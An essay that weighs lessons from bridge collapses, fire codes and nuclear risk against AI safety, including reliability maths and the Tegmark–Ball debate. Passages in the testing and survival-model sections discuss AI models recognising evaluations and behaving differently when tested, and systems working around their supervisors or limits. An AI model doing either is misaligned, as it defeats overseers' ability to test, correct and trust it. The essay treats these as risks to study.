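Henry Petroski, an engineer and historian at Duke University, made the idea well known. In the early 1990s he speculated that another bridge, most likely a cable-stayed one, was due to fail around 2000. No cable-stayed bridge fell, but in June 2000 London's new Millennium Bridge, a footbridge, swayed so badly that it closed after three days. Petroski argued in American Scientist (2004) that this fulfilled the prediction. When a road bridge in Minneapolis collapsed in 2007, he told Discover that the collapse might still be within the predicted range.

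A prediction isn't worth much if either a swaying footbridge or a collapse seven years late can satisfy it, and five dates chosen from a long list of accidents can't establish a cycle. Other bridges fell between those dates for other reasons. A crack in one steel bar brought down the Silver Bridge over the Ohio River in 1967, killing 46 people, and the Schoharie Creek Bridge in New York fell in 1987 after floods washed away the ground under a pier.

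Petroski's explanation is more convincing than his timetable. Success seems to make engineers overreach, and the inspector of the Dee bridge passed a design he distrusted because others like it were standing. Petroski (1995), in *Case Histories and the Study of Structural Failures*, added that engineers have paid least attention to past failures during long periods of rapid technical progress. If he is right, a record of harmless AI systems is weak evidence that a much more capable one will be harmless, at least if greater capability can bring out effects that didn't matter before, as greater length did in bridges.

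### Strength and load

Engineers design each part of a bridge to be stronger than its expected load requires. For most of the twentieth century, they set this margin with a safety factor. They divided the stress at which a steel member would fail by a number such as 1.82, chosen by experience and judgment, and kept the working stress below the result. One weakness of this method is that it treats all loads alike, although designers can predict a bridge's own weight far better than its traffic.

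AASHTO's current method, first published in 1994, allows for the difference. Caltrans, California's transport department, explains the method in its *Bridge Design Specifications* (2024). Designers multiply the weight of the structure by 1.25 but the traffic load by 1.75, and they reduce the strength they credit to each part according to how uncertain that strength is.

These multipliers come from an estimate of how often load will exceed strength. Call the strength *R* and the load *Q*. Steel varies from batch to batch and traffic from day to day, so each has an average and a standard deviation, σ, which measures how widely it varies. If both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution and neither affects the other, the reliability index is

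β = (average *R* − average *Q*) / √(σ*R*² + σ*Q*²)

Suppose a girder's strength averages 170 units with a standard deviation of 12, and the heaviest load it will meet averages 100 with a standard deviation of 16. The margin between them averages 70 and has a standard deviation of √(144 + 256) = 20, so the index is 3.5. If the margin is normally distributed, the chance that it falls below zero and the girder fails is about 2.3 in 10,000. Much of a bridge's safety comes from knowing what load it will carry. If the load's standard deviation doubles to 32, the index drops to about 2 and the chance of failure rises to about 2 in 100, even though the girder's strength and the average load are unchanged.

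| Reliability index | Chance that load exceeds strength | Where engineers meet it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6 or 7 in 100 | some existing short-span bridges |
| 2.5 | about 6 in 1,000 | one of the levels used to rate existing bridges |
| 3.5 | about 2.3 in 10,000 | the target for new bridges |

AASHTO (2010) rounded the probability for new bridges to 2 in 10,000 over a design life of 75 years, or 2.7 in a million per year. This is the chance that a single member, such as one girder, reaches its limit, not the chance that the whole bridge falls down. The engineer Dennis Mertz explained in ASPIRE's *AASHTO LRFD* (2008) that when one girder in a row starts to give way, its neighbours take up some of its load, so the whole bridge is safer than any one part. Nobody can say exactly how much safer, because there is little data on the failure of whole bridges.

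Mertz also said that the people who wrote the code got the target by analysing a sample of bridges that engineers had designed by an older method. The bridges' members had an average failure probability of about 2 in 10,000, which the code writers judged safe enough and made the standard. Sampling existing bridges may have introduced a little survivorship bias, but so few had fallen that it probably doesn't matter. AI developers couldn't set a target in the same way, because they have no long record of similar systems that people agree are safe enough.

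The calculation covers only the kinds of failure that engineers include in it, so they add other protections. Suppliers test steel and concrete against published grades. The design code lists limit states, which are conditions a bridge must not reach, such as cracking under repeated traffic or collapse in an earthquake. In the US, a licensed engineer takes responsibility for the design and can lose the licence for negligence. Inspectors keep checking the bridge for as long as it is in use, and the government changed how they work after the Silver Bridge fell. Each link in that bridge's suspension chain had only two bars, so when one broke, the other could not hold the link together.

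### The Key Bridge

On 26 March 2024, the container ship *Dali* lost power and hit a main pier of the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore. The bridge collapsed and six members of a road crew died. Inspectors had found the bridge in satisfactory condition in 2021 and 2023. Nothing suggests they were wrong about the state of the concrete and steel, but their job didn't include working out whether a modern ship could knock the bridge down.

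Since 1991, AASHTO has had a method for estimating the risk that a ship will bring down a bridge, developed after a ship did so in Tampa Bay in 1980. For each pier and each class of ship, engineers multiply the number of ships that pass in a year by the probability that a ship goes off course, the probability that it then hits the pier, and the probability that the impact brings down the bridge. They also multiply by a factor that accounts for anything shielding the pier. They then add up the results to get the expected frequency of collapse per year. The highest frequency AASHTO accepts is 0.0001 for critical or essential bridges and 0.001 for the rest.

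After the Key Bridge fell, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) calculated how often a bridge like it would be expected to collapse from a ship collision. The NTSB's *Safeguarding Bridges from Vessel Strikes* (2025) gives an annual frequency of 0.002921, or about once in 340 years, which is 29 times the threshold for a critical bridge. At that rate, a bridge would have about a 20% chance of collapsing from a ship collision over 75 years, compared with under 1% at the threshold.

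The bridge's owner, the Maryland Transportation Authority, had never done the calculation, and nobody could require it to, because the bridge opened in 1977 and the requirement covers only newer designs. AASHTO had only recommended the calculation for older bridges. The owner also had some misleading evidence that the pier was safe. In 1980 a ship about one-tenth the weight of the *Dali* had hit the same pier, and the fender had stopped it. Workers rebuilt the fender to the original design, but ships grew over the following decades. The NTSB identified 68 other bridges whose owners hadn't assessed this risk against recent traffic, so nobody knows whether those bridges are safe.

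Engineers had named the failure mode that destroyed the Key Bridge, published a formula for it and set a threshold, but the bridge was still lost because nobody applied them. Investigators could at least work out within a year how far the bridge had exceeded the accepted risk, which nobody can yet do for a general-purpose AI system.

### What the system is for

A bridge has to carry a known kind of traffic across a particular gap for several decades. A chess program has an equally definite job. A general-purpose AI model may draft a letter for one person and help another diagnose a rash, and its developer doesn't know what the next person will want.

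Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, the critic who had accused Pinker of misquotation, argued in the journal *First Monday* in 2024 that safety testing is impossible for artificial general intelligence (AGI), the broadly capable kind of system that several laboratories say they want to build. Engineers can evaluate a system with a specific application by their usual principles, because they can compare what it does with what it is supposed to do. A system that is supposed to do everything has no specification to test it against. Gebru and Torres thought researchers should build systems for defined tasks and stop treating AGI as an obvious goal, rather than look for better tests.

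Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, find that developers often neglect specifications even where they could write them. Many came to see machine learning as an entirely new kind of software and abandoned requirements engineering, the practice of stating what a system must do and checking the design against it. The paper also describes a case where a definite purpose wasn't enough. A US health-care model was supposed to identify the sickest patients for extra help, and its developers used past medical costs as a measure of illness. Black patients had lower costs than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers missed this bias even though they had been worried about bias. Their mistake was close to the one Russell warns about, because the objective they gave the model differed from their intended purpose.

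A defender of general systems could answer Gebru and Torres that nobody specifies everything steel is for either. Mills test steel to a grade, and engineers then check each bridge or crane they make from it. A hospital could likewise test a general model against a standard for reading scans, without testing unrelated abilities such as writing poetry. This is a good answer where somebody controls how the model is used, but a weaker one for a public chatbot, whose users decide what it is for. It also depends on test results for the model carrying over to the product. Steel has much the same strength in a bridge as in a laboratory, but Kroll and colleagues emphasise that components which all work correctly can still combine into a dangerous system.

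Regulators could also start from unacceptable outcomes. AASHTO's rule on ships limits the frequency of collapse, and a regulator could similarly ask AI developers to show that the chance of their system helping someone make a biological weapon, for example, is below some figure. Safety engineers already do roughly this. According to Kroll and colleagues, these engineers define the losses they want to avoid, then look for conditions that could lead to them. This seems enough to defeat the claim that nobody can test a general system for safety at all, because one can list outcomes to avoid without listing every intended use. Russell might object that people who can't write down everything they value will also leave disasters off the list. They probably will, but listing the worst outcomes is far easier than describing everything people want.

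Showing that a system meets such a limit is harder. The ship calculation relies on traffic records, the geometry of the channel and the strength of the piers. Nobody has comparable figures for an AI system, or even an agreed way to divide the probability of disaster into measurable parts.

### A theory of failure

Engineers need to know how a failure happens before they can divide it into parts. They can calculate, for example, when a steel column will buckle. AI researchers know many ways in which systems go wrong, such as incomplete objectives or training data that differ from the conditions of use, but they usually can't inspect a model and work out what it will do. A large model consists of billions of numbers that a training process has adjusted, and nobody chose them individually. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) described the methods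 then available for explaining why a general-purpose model produces a particular output as "severely limited". Researchers have improved these methods since, but developers still can't calculate when a model will fail as structural engineers can for a girder.

The engineers of the second Quebec Bridge didn't have a full theory of columns either, but they made up for it with more metal, and the bridge has stood for over a century. The equivalent in AI isn't obvious. More computing power tends to make a model more capable, which is more like lengthening the span. A closer match is probably containment, which means limiting what a system can reach and do, and having people or other software check its actions. Like extra steel, containment costs money. It also makes the product less convenient, so developers have a reason to use less of it. But while an engineer can estimate how much strength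 another ton of steel will add to a bridge, nobody has a similar estimate of how much safer another restriction will make an AI system.

### Loads that react

The formula for the reliability index is valid only if load and strength are independent. That assumption is reasonable for most bridges, since a weak girder doesn't make lorries heavier. With AI, the load is whatever people ask the system to do and the conditions it encounters while doing it, and some people deliberately look for the system's weaknesses. Someone who wants a chatbot's help with a crime can try one wording after another until one works, and then share it with others.

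The girder from the earlier example shows roughly how much this matters. If the averages and standard deviations stay the same but the heaviest loads always arrive where the girder is weakest, the two standard deviations add up, and the margin's standard deviation is 12 + 16 = 28 instead of 20. The index falls from 3.5 to 2.5, and the probability of failure rises from 2.3 to about 62 in 10,000. Real attackers can raise it further, because they aren't limited to the usual range of loads.

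Loads on bridges occasionally react to the structure. People push slightly sideways with each step, and the designers of the Millennium Bridge did not account for this force because it had never mattered before. When the deck began to sway, people fell into step to keep their balance, which made it sway more. Engineers altered the bridge to control the motion, and it reopened in February 2002. So engineers can deal with a load that reacts, at least when it does so in a regular way. But people who attack AI systems change their methods once a developer has blocked the old ones, so computer security, where defenders expect to go on repairing weaknesses indefinitely, is a better comparison here than structural engineering.

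Russell's deeper worry is that the system itself would look for ways around its limits if they interfered with its objective. Bridge engineers have no experience of this, because a bridge doesn't look for weaknesses in its own structure.

### Tests that resemble use

A year before the Millennium Bridge opened, engineers in Paris tested another new footbridge, the Passerelle Solferino, by having 150 people dance on it to a beat chosen to expose any tendency to sway. The bridge then opened to the public, swayed under the crowd and closed the same day. The test was sensible, but it didn't reproduce the effect of people walking.

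AI developers rely heavily on benchmarks, standard sets of questions or tasks that produce a score. Kroll and colleagues complain that developers treat good scores on bias, toxicity or alignment as if they established safety. They argue that a score describes a model, but whether anyone gets hurt also depends on who uses the model, for what, and what happens when it makes a mistake. A hospital might therefore learn very little from a better benchmark about whether its nurses will catch the model's errors.

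Testing AI is also harder because models, unlike bridges, can often recognize a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could distinguish tests from real use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. The 2026 edition of the international report that Bengio chairs concluded that this had become more common and had made testing before release less reliable. This doesn't require cunning, since tests tend to be tidier than real requests, and models learn from large amounts of text, some of which discusses tests.

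In 2015 US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel engines to detect an official emissions test and run more cleanly during it. Engineers had written that deception into the software, whereas in training an AI model can develop the ability to recognise a test without anyone intending it.

A good test result is less informative if the model recognises the test, although recognising it doesn't prove that the model behaves worse at other times. The estimate of how easily testing can miss a rare fault like the Pentium's holds only if the fault is as likely to appear in a test as in use. If a model does something harmful in one real case out of a thousand, but never when it recognises a test, a billion tests that it recognises would not reveal the problem. Developers can try to make tests more realistic. They can also monitor a system after release, as inspectors keep returning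 to a bridge, but people are already relying on it by then.

### A profession with standards

Kroll and colleagues observe, much as Russell does, that people talk about "responsible" or "trustworthy" AI but that nobody talks about "responsible civil engineering" in the same way. They attribute the difference to the well-established rules and oversight in civil engineering and medicine, both within and outside the profession, which make safety measures normal and enforceable. If they are right, civil engineers can simply say "building bridges" because codes, licences and courts already deal with people who build them badly. Governments have begun to regulate AI, and the US standards agency NIST has published a framework for managing its risks, but nobody needs a professional licence to train a powerful model.

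Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, thinks AI laboratories use the language of safety engineering without its rigor. In a 2025 paper with Sarah Myers West, she accused them of "safety revisionism", meaning that they replace established safety methods and terms with ill-defined ones. In fields such as aviation, an engineer who calls a system safe has to identify the hazards in a particular use, estimate how likely and severe the harm would be, and show that the risk is acceptable by a standard society has agreed on. Reporting how often a model refused harmful requests in a test is only a small part of this.

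Borrowed engineering terms matter when they lead people to trust AI as they trust engineering, though some of this dispute is only about words, and a new field may need its own. Outsiders can check a bridge against AASHTO's numerical threshold, as the NTSB did in Baltimore. In their own safety policies, AI laboratories mostly define thresholds as abilities, such as giving real help with a cyberattack, and promise stronger safeguards for models that reach them. These thresholds can be useful, but they don't specify how much risk the laboratory will accept, and the laboratory usually decides for itself whether a model has reached them.

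Even a good standard depends on how people respond to bad news. Kroll and colleagues list lessons that organisations keep failing to learn from disasters, and several would fit Quebec, where managers worried about delay and nobody on the site had the authority to overrule Cooper. One of their modern examples is Silicon Valley Bank, where risk staff changed the assumptions in their model after a test showed that rising interest rates would hurt the bank. The bank collapsed about two and a half years later, after rates rose. Kroll and colleagues see the same habits in AI companies that treat development as a race and give their safety reviewers no power to stop a release.

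They are less convincing when they refuse to consider dangers from hypothetical future AI because discussing them distracts from the risks of real systems. It may well distract people, but one of their own lessons is that organisations underestimate risk because they can't imagine what might go wrong. The designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, for example, did not foresee the motion that destroyed it.

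Kroll and colleagues do find one enforceable standard inside the technology industry. At large internet companies, site reliability engineers set an "error budget", the amount of failure a service is allowed over a given period. When a service uses up its budget, new features have to wait. Managers can often overrule this, but they then have to account for what went wrong. The system works because managers commit to it in advance and because outages cost the company money.

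Harm to other people may cost the company much less. In such cases, Kroll and colleagues think the commitment has to come from outside, for instance through regulation. Bridge owners are similar. When the *Dali* hit the Key Bridge, AASHTO had been recommending the calculation for 33 years, but the bridge's owner hadn't done it.

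## When can a technology be made safe by learning from mistakes?

Engineers learned much of what they know about building safe bridges by studying collapses. They could do this because society survives a bridge collapse, however terrible, and can investigate it. Max Tegmark argues that society may not survive an accident with the most powerful technologies to learn from it.

In a 2017 essay for public radio, NHPR's *How To Make AI The Best Thing To Happen To Us*, Max Tegmark wrote that people invented the fire extinguisher after accidents with fire and the seat belt after accidents with cars. But he called learning from mistakes an awful strategy for nuclear weapons or superintelligent AI, "where even a single mistake is unacceptable". In his 2018 TED talk, reproduced in Amara's *How to get empowered, not overpowered, by AI*, he added that people should get such technologies right the first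 time because they might not get another chance.

Tegmark describes safety as a race between the power of technology and the wisdom with which people manage it. He argues that learning from mistakes kept wisdom ahead while technology was weak, but he doesn't conclude that people should give up AI. He told VentureBeat that when people ask whether he is for or against AI, he asks whether they are for or against fire, which everyone wants for heating homes but not for arson.

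Tegmark's model of how to do better is the Apollo programme. Before NASA put astronauts on top of explosive fuel tanks and sent them where nobody could help them, it worked through everything that could go wrong. He calls this safety engineering, not scaremongering.

But NASA also learned from mistakes. In January 1967 a fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 during a rehearsal on the launch pad. Their cabin was full of pure oxygen, and they couldn't open the hatch, which swung inwards. NASA redesigned the hatch, removed flammable materials and stopped using pure oxygen in the cabin at launch. It then flew four crewed missions, most of them attempting more than the one before, before Apollo 11 landed on the Moon. The landing worked the first time partly because NASA had learned from mistakes made on the ground.

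### Bombs and reactors

Tegmark's nuclear examples are usually about weapons. He told VentureBeat that nobody would want to have an accidental nuclear war between the US and Russia, with thousands of mushroom clouds, and then learn from the mistake. Such a war would be at least close to an irrecoverable failure, one that leaves nobody able to correct the mistake. In late 2025, Tegmark debated Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, in *Superintelligence*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He cited calculations that a nuclear war with Russia could, at worst, kill 99% of Americans and leave about 3 million alive. He thought losing control of superintelligence would be worse because it might leave no survivors.

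Even with nuclear weapons, most mistakes have been survivable. In January 1966 an American bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs collided with a tanker aircraft over Palomares in Spain. The conventional explosives in two of the bombs went off and scattered plutonium over farmland, but there was no nuclear explosion. Two years later another nuclear-armed bomber crashed near Thule in Greenland, and the US stopped keeping such bombers routinely in the air. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Washington and Moscow set up a direct line so that their leaders could communicate quickly in an emergency. People learned from all these scares. Tegmark presumably means nuclear war, the mistake they couldn't risk making. His wording makes it easy to forget that a technology capable of irrecoverable failure can also fail in smaller ways that people learn from.

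The argument changes if the example is reactors rather than weapons. A reactor accident can make a region uninhabitable for generations, but engineers elsewhere can still study the causes and alter their own plants. An accident can therefore do far too much harm to be acceptable and still be recoverable. A listener who pictures a reactor when Tegmark says "nuclear" will think he means that accidents do great harm, and will miss his point about whether we get a second chance.

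In the debate with Ball, Tegmark used reactors to argue for a numerical risk threshold like the ones bridge engineers use. He said that a company must show that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years before it can start building. (In the US, regulators use this figure as a goal, but it is not a legal limit.) Someone could accept such a threshold for AI and still believe that people would recover from any AI disaster.

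### Bostrom's version

Nick Bostrom made much the same argument in *Existential Risks* in 2002. He sorted risks by how many people they affect and by whether the victims can recover. The theft of a car is personal and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. An existential risk is global and terminal, and threatens to wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

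Bostrom thought that people's attitudes to risk came from managing recurring hazards, such as epidemics, earthquakes, wars and industrial accidents, by trial and error. He included Chernobyl among these hazards, and wrote that reactors have "a zero chance of destroying the whole planet". He argued that people can't handle existential risks by seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from the experience, so they have to anticipate dangers nobody has witnessed and pay for precautions in advance.

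Steve Fuller, in an essay for IEET, a think-tank on emerging technologies, objected that a disaster is much more likely to kill a large part of humanity than all of it. If so, there would be survivors to learn from it. But they would need the power to act on what they learned. People living under an AI system they couldn't switch off might understand their mistake and still be unable to correct it, which is why Bostrom's definition doesn't require extinction. On the other hand, a disaster could kill hundreds of millions and leave the rest able to prevent a second one.

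Bostrom's earliest example of a man-made existential risk is the first atomic bomb test, in July 1945. Some physicists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They couldn't test this safely, so they did calculations and concluded that the fire wouldn't spread. Bostrom still counts the test as a risk, because people have to act on what they know at the time.

The physicists on that project got the answer right without any trial because they had a good theory of nuclear reactions. But in March 1954, American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll that was two and a half times as powerful as they had predicted, because they had misjudged how one form of lithium would behave. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. The philosopher Toby Ord discusses both calculations in *The Precipice* (2020). The Bikini error is a reason to doubt that theory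 alone can make AI safe, since the weapons scientists understood their bombs much better than AI researchers understand large models.

### Where people disagree

Written out, the argument that Tegmark and Bostrom share has four premises:

1. People can correct a mistake only if they survive it and still have the power to act.
2. The worst possible mistake with a technology grows with the technology's power.
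3. Beyond some level of power, the worst mistake is irrecoverable.
4. Advanced AI is beyond that level.

Nobody is likely to dispute that people can't correct a mistake after it has killed them. The premise that more powerful technologies make worse mistakes possible is less certain, because design also affects how bad the worst mistake can be. Bostrom discussed tiny self-replicating machines that might escape and consume living things, and pointed out that engineers could seal them in or make them depend on a chemical that doesn't occur in the wild. Weak technologies can also do great damage if people use enough of them. Manufacturers introduced CFCs around 1930 as a safer gas for refrigerators, and by the 1980s they had thinned the ozone layer that protects life from ultraviolet light. Still, the premise seems right as a rough tendency. It's also hard to deny that some possible technology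 could cause irrecoverable harm, since an engineered virus might.

Most of the dispute is therefore about whether advanced AI belongs in that class. Ball accepted that the laws of physics don't rule out very dangerous AI. He could describe how a model might help someone make a virus and how the virus would spread, but he hadn't seen as persuasive an account of how AI would cause extinction. When the host asked him for the probability of doom, he said 0.01%, but he later wrote that he had made the number up on the spot because he didn't consider the concept serious.

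Tegmark replied that nobody had seen an extinction yet, or they wouldn't be having the debate. This is correct, but it doesn't give Ball the account he wanted. If the historical record can't contain an extinction, Tegmark has to argue from what such systems could do and why people would fail to control them. Here he relies on the worry about objectives that he shares with Russell, and the fire example adds nothing to it.

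Even if Tegmark is right about AI, learning from mistakes is useless only if the irrecoverable mistake comes before people have learned from smaller ones how to avoid it.

### Surviving ten rounds

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose people build ten generations of some technology, and each carries a 10% chance of irrecoverable failure. The figure is invented. If nobody learns anything along the way, the chance of getting through all ten is

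0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

Now suppose that lessons from each round halve the chance of disaster in the next, so that it drops from 10% to 5%, then 2.5%, and so on:

0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × … ≈ 0.81

With learning, the chance of survival stays at about 81% no matter how many more rounds people go through. Without learning, it falls to about 0.5% after fifty rounds.

More than half of the risk that remains is in the first round, before anyone has learned anything. Only foresight can reduce that part. If careful planning halves the starting chance to 5%, the results for ten rounds are:

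| Chance of disaster in the first round | Nobody learns | Lessons halve the chance after each round |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 81% |
| 5% | 60% | 90% |

Over ten rounds, steady learning helps more than this amount of foresight. If everything depends on a single round, foresight raises the chance of survival from 90% to 95%, while learning has no effect.

The assumption that lessons halve the chance needs defending. An irrecoverable failure ends the series, so all the lessons have to come from smaller failures, and they help only if the smaller failures have the same causes. Let *c* be the share of the original danger that gives this kind of warning. The chance of disaster in round *k* is then

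*p*ₖ = 0.1 × [(1 − *c*) + *c*/2ᵏ⁻¹]

If *c* is 1, every cause of disaster also produces smaller failures, and the chance of surviving ten rounds is 81%. If *c* is 0, none does, and that chance is 35%. If half the danger comes without warning, the chance of disaster never falls below 5% a round, and the chance of surviving ten rounds is about 54%.

The model can also represent Tegmark's race. Suppose lessons halve the danger after each round, but the greater power of the next generation doubles it. The two effects cancel out, so the developer is no safer than at the start despite learning from every failure, and the chance of survival is again 35%.

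Whether AI's small failures warn of large ones probably depends on the failure mode. A chatbot that invents a court case shows what could happen if a hospital trusts it with drug doses. The hard case is a system that works around the people supervising it. Weak systems might try this clumsily and get caught, which would give developers plenty of warning. But developers who train a system until they no longer catch it may have removed only the attempts they can see. Both outcomes are plausible, and which one we assume affects the answer far more than the exact figure for the first round does.

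Warnings can also be ambiguous. After the accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in 1979, according to The New Republic's *Lessons of Chernobyl*, critics said that it had almost killed thousands, while some advocates said that the worst conceivable accident had happened and hurt nobody. A record without disasters is no easier to interpret. In the model without learning, people have better than a one-in-three chance of surviving ten rounds, and the survivors' record would look the same as one from a perfectly safe technology. Toxic chemicals and nuclear power in the United States had produced close calls but no catastrophe, and Morone and Woodhouse (1988), in *Averting Catastrophe*, asked how much of this was due to luck and how much to deliberate protection.

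### How people learned from fire

Tegmark's story of the fire extinguisher leaves out how long the learning took. People had used fire for hundreds of thousands of years before George Manby, an English inventor, made a portable pressurised extinguisher in the 1810s. The learning was quicker with cars. Karl Benz patented his in 1886, and the US government required seat belts in new cars from 1968.

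Londoners had known for centuries what made their houses burn. The city's building rules of 1189 encouraged stone walls between neighbours, and after a fire in 1212 the city banned new thatched roofs. In the early 1600s the king ordered Londoners to build in brick, but many ignored him. In September 1666, when most houses were still timber, a fire burned through the city for four days. It destroyed about 13,000 houses and left perhaps 70,000 people homeless.

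Parliament passed a rebuilding act the following February. It required brick or stone, fixed the thickness of walls for four classes of house and provided for wider streets. Surveyors enforced the rules, and a tax on coal paid for much of the public work. But the act covered only the City, and in 1676 a fire destroyed hundreds of houses in Southwark, across the river. Parliament legislated again in 1707 and 1709 to deal with wooden cornices and window frames, which had helped flames spread along the fronts of brick houses.

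Londoners knew that wood burns long before the Great Fire of 1666. The fire gave the authorities a reason to require less flammable buildings, and it destroyed many of the old ones that would have been expensive to replace.

On 25 March 1911 a fire in the Triangle shirtwaist factory in New York killed 146 garment workers, most of them young immigrant women. It began on the eighth floor, but the fire brigade's ladders reached only to the sixth. One of the doors to the stairs was locked, and the outside fire escape collapsed under the people on it. The building had a supposedly fireproof frame and is still standing. Its builders had learned from earlier fires how to keep a building from being destroyed, but this did little to protect the people inside.

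New York State set up a commission to investigate factories and over the next few years passed more than thirty laws on exits, sprinklers, fire drills and working conditions. The National Fire Protection Association, which had focused on protecting property, formed a committee on safety to life in 1913 and published a code for building exits in 1927. These changes came only after 146 people had died, although inventors had been selling automatic sprinklers since the 1870s and a factory fire in nearby Newark had killed about 25 people four months earlier. Not every employer or state learned the lesson. In 1991, 25 workers died in a fire at a chicken-processing plant in Hamlet, North Carolina, where managers had locked several doors. The state had never inspected the plant for safety in its eleven years of operation.

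Few hazards are likely to be easier to learn from than fire. It does its damage within hours, usually in one place, and investigators can often work out how it spread. Wood burns the same way in other towns, and there have always been other towns left whose people could change their rules. If people were still slow to learn from fire, a technology with less visible failures will need much better institutions or more time.

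Asbestos is an example of a less visible failure in fire safety. Builders used it to protect steel frames and boilers partly because it doesn't burn. People who breathed in its fibres often fell ill decades later, by which time it was in millions of buildings. For a long time, most builders learned from their experience with asbestos only that it worked.

### Experience first, rules later

People needed experience with fire before they could write New York's fire code. In the 2025 debate, Ball made a similar argument about technology in general. He said that Americans usually build a technology, gain experience with it, deal with demonstrated harm through the courts, and gradually turn what they learn into standards. He argued that regulators who write standards without that experience tend to make them unrealistic and burdensome. Ball also argued that nobody can determine by speculation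 whether superintelligence is safe, so researchers have to build large parts of it in a constrained setting to find out. LeCun makes a similar argument using the example of jet engines.

Tegmark, who agreed with most of this, then brought up fire. He said people didn't overregulate fire when they first discovered it, and that fire codes and fire engines came later. He thought the same approach would suit most AI, including driverless cars and AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. He wanted proof of safety in advance only for systems above the threshold, mainly superintelligence.

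So Tegmark and Ball agree almost entirely about fire, but they disagree about timing. Tegmark asked when standards for AI would arrive. Ball said they would come gradually, over the next decade or more, and acknowledged that this might be after superintelligence. If Tegmark is right about the threshold, standards that arrive then would be too late. Ball accepts this timing because he thinks an irrecoverable failure is very unlikely.

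Ball also described changing his mind. In 2024 he opposed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from AI, because he doubted that just training larger models would make them dangerous. But he said that a model with demonstrable powers of deliberate reasoning would change his view. OpenAI released such a model, o1, around the time the governor vetoed the bill. Ball then raised his estimate of the danger from biological and cyber attacks, and later supported a narrower law, SB 53. He was able to learn this without anyone dying because he had decided beforehand what would count as a warning. This can work for other dangers if the warning appears early enough and people remember what they said they would do about it.

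Medicine has a more organised way of learning without disasters. Tegmark used the drug thalidomide as an example, but he wrongly said it had caused over 100,000 American babies to be born without arms or legs. The usual estimate is around 10,000 affected babies worldwide. Very few were American, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the drug without better evidence.

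The true story helps Tegmark more than his version does, since Kelsey prevented most of the harm in her country by demanding proof first. It also supports Ball a little, because her agency had the power to refuse only under a 1938 law, which Congress passed after a medicine made with a poisonous solvent had killed more than 100 people. The proof that drug regulators demand also comes from trials, in which researchers give a new medicine to a few people, watch for harm and stop if they find it, so their mistakes stay small. That is close to what Ball wants for AI, and Tegmark proposed clinical trials as the model for his own licensing scheme. Doctors can reliably stop giving someone a pill, but it is unclear whether a constrained setting can contain a very capable AI system as reliably.

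### Goodin and Wildavsky

Much the same dispute took place over nuclear power a generation earlier. The political philosopher Robert Goodin argued against trial and error in "No Moral Nukes", a 1980 article in *Ethics*. He thought it suits a technology only if people have good reason to expect errors to be small and can recognise them quickly and correct them. In his view, nuclear power met neither condition, because the physics that allows small accidents also allows large ones, and harm from radiation or leaking waste might not show up until it was too late to change policy.

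Resources' *The Faustian Bargain* describes fission as an "unforgiving" technology because someone will have to watch over the dangerous waste essentially forever, even if people use reactors for only a few decades. If they learned that nuclear power had been a mistake and shut every plant, they would still have the waste. AI has a milder version of this problem when a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, since nobody can then recall all the copies.

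Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley, thought that such arguments would make the world more dangerous. In *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky, 1979), a letter to *American Scientist* dated four days after the Three Mile Island accident began, he attacked the rule that nobody may try anything without a guarantee against error. He wrote that the steam engine would never have passed such a test. The first models of anything are unreliable, and people make later ones safer by finding the faults. If they build fewer, more faults stay hidden. He parodied the demand for a guarantee with a line from a gangster film, "your first mistake will be your last". Tegmark seriously makes nearly the same claim about superintelligence.

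Besides stressing the value of experience, Wildavsky argued that proving no harm will occur is very expensive, because someone has to rule out one possibility after another, and that money can't then be spent on dealing with harm nobody foresaw. He also argued that refusing a new technology leaves people with the dangers of the old one. He therefore wanted to compare the safety of nuclear energy with that of other affordable sources, and he pointed out that more expensive power would hurt the poor most.

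Wildavsky developed the argument in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but held that resilience, the ability to recover from trouble and learn from it, is usually the better strategy. Precautions can also create dangers of their own. In *Nuclear Power Regulation*, Wildavsky and Nichols warned that a nuclear plant's safety systems may interfere with one another, so adding more doesn't necessarily make the plant safer.

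To some extent Goodin and Wildavsky were answering different questions. Wildavsky's best arguments are against demanding certainty, but Goodin's conditions require good reason to expect small errors, not certainty. People had good reason to expect this with the steam engine, since boiler explosions killed people but could not have killed a whole country's population.

Goodin's argument about physics is weaker than it looks, because if small and large reactor accidents have the same physical causes, a small one is a good warning of a large one. In the model, *c* is then high, and learning works well as long as the small accidents come first. His argument about delayed harm is much stronger, because trial and error can do little about an error that nobody notices for thirty years, as the case of asbestos shows.

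The weakness in Wildavsky's argument is that it assumes there will be survivors. Resilience, as he describes it, depends on wealth, knowledge and working organisations, all of which an irrecoverable failure could destroy. His advice to diversify relies on the same assumption. He recommended using several sources of energy so that people could fall back on the others if one failed, and he would have wanted to limit nuclear power if it had threatened to dominate. Diversifying is sensible when each failure stays local, but it can be harmful when any single failure would be irrecoverable. If ten companies each build a system with an independent 1% chance of irrecoverable failure, the chance that at least one system fails this way is almost 10%.

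Even so, Wildavsky's work shows why Tegmark's position is difficult. In an article for Econlib, he and his son Adam wrote that before people can prevent a harm, they need to know what it will be, how probable it is, and which remedies will work. People know very little of this about superintelligence. In his 1979 letter, Wildavsky wrote that anticipation depends on experience or theory, and that where experience is unsafe, "only theory is left". AI researchers don't yet have a theory good enough to rely on in place of experience.

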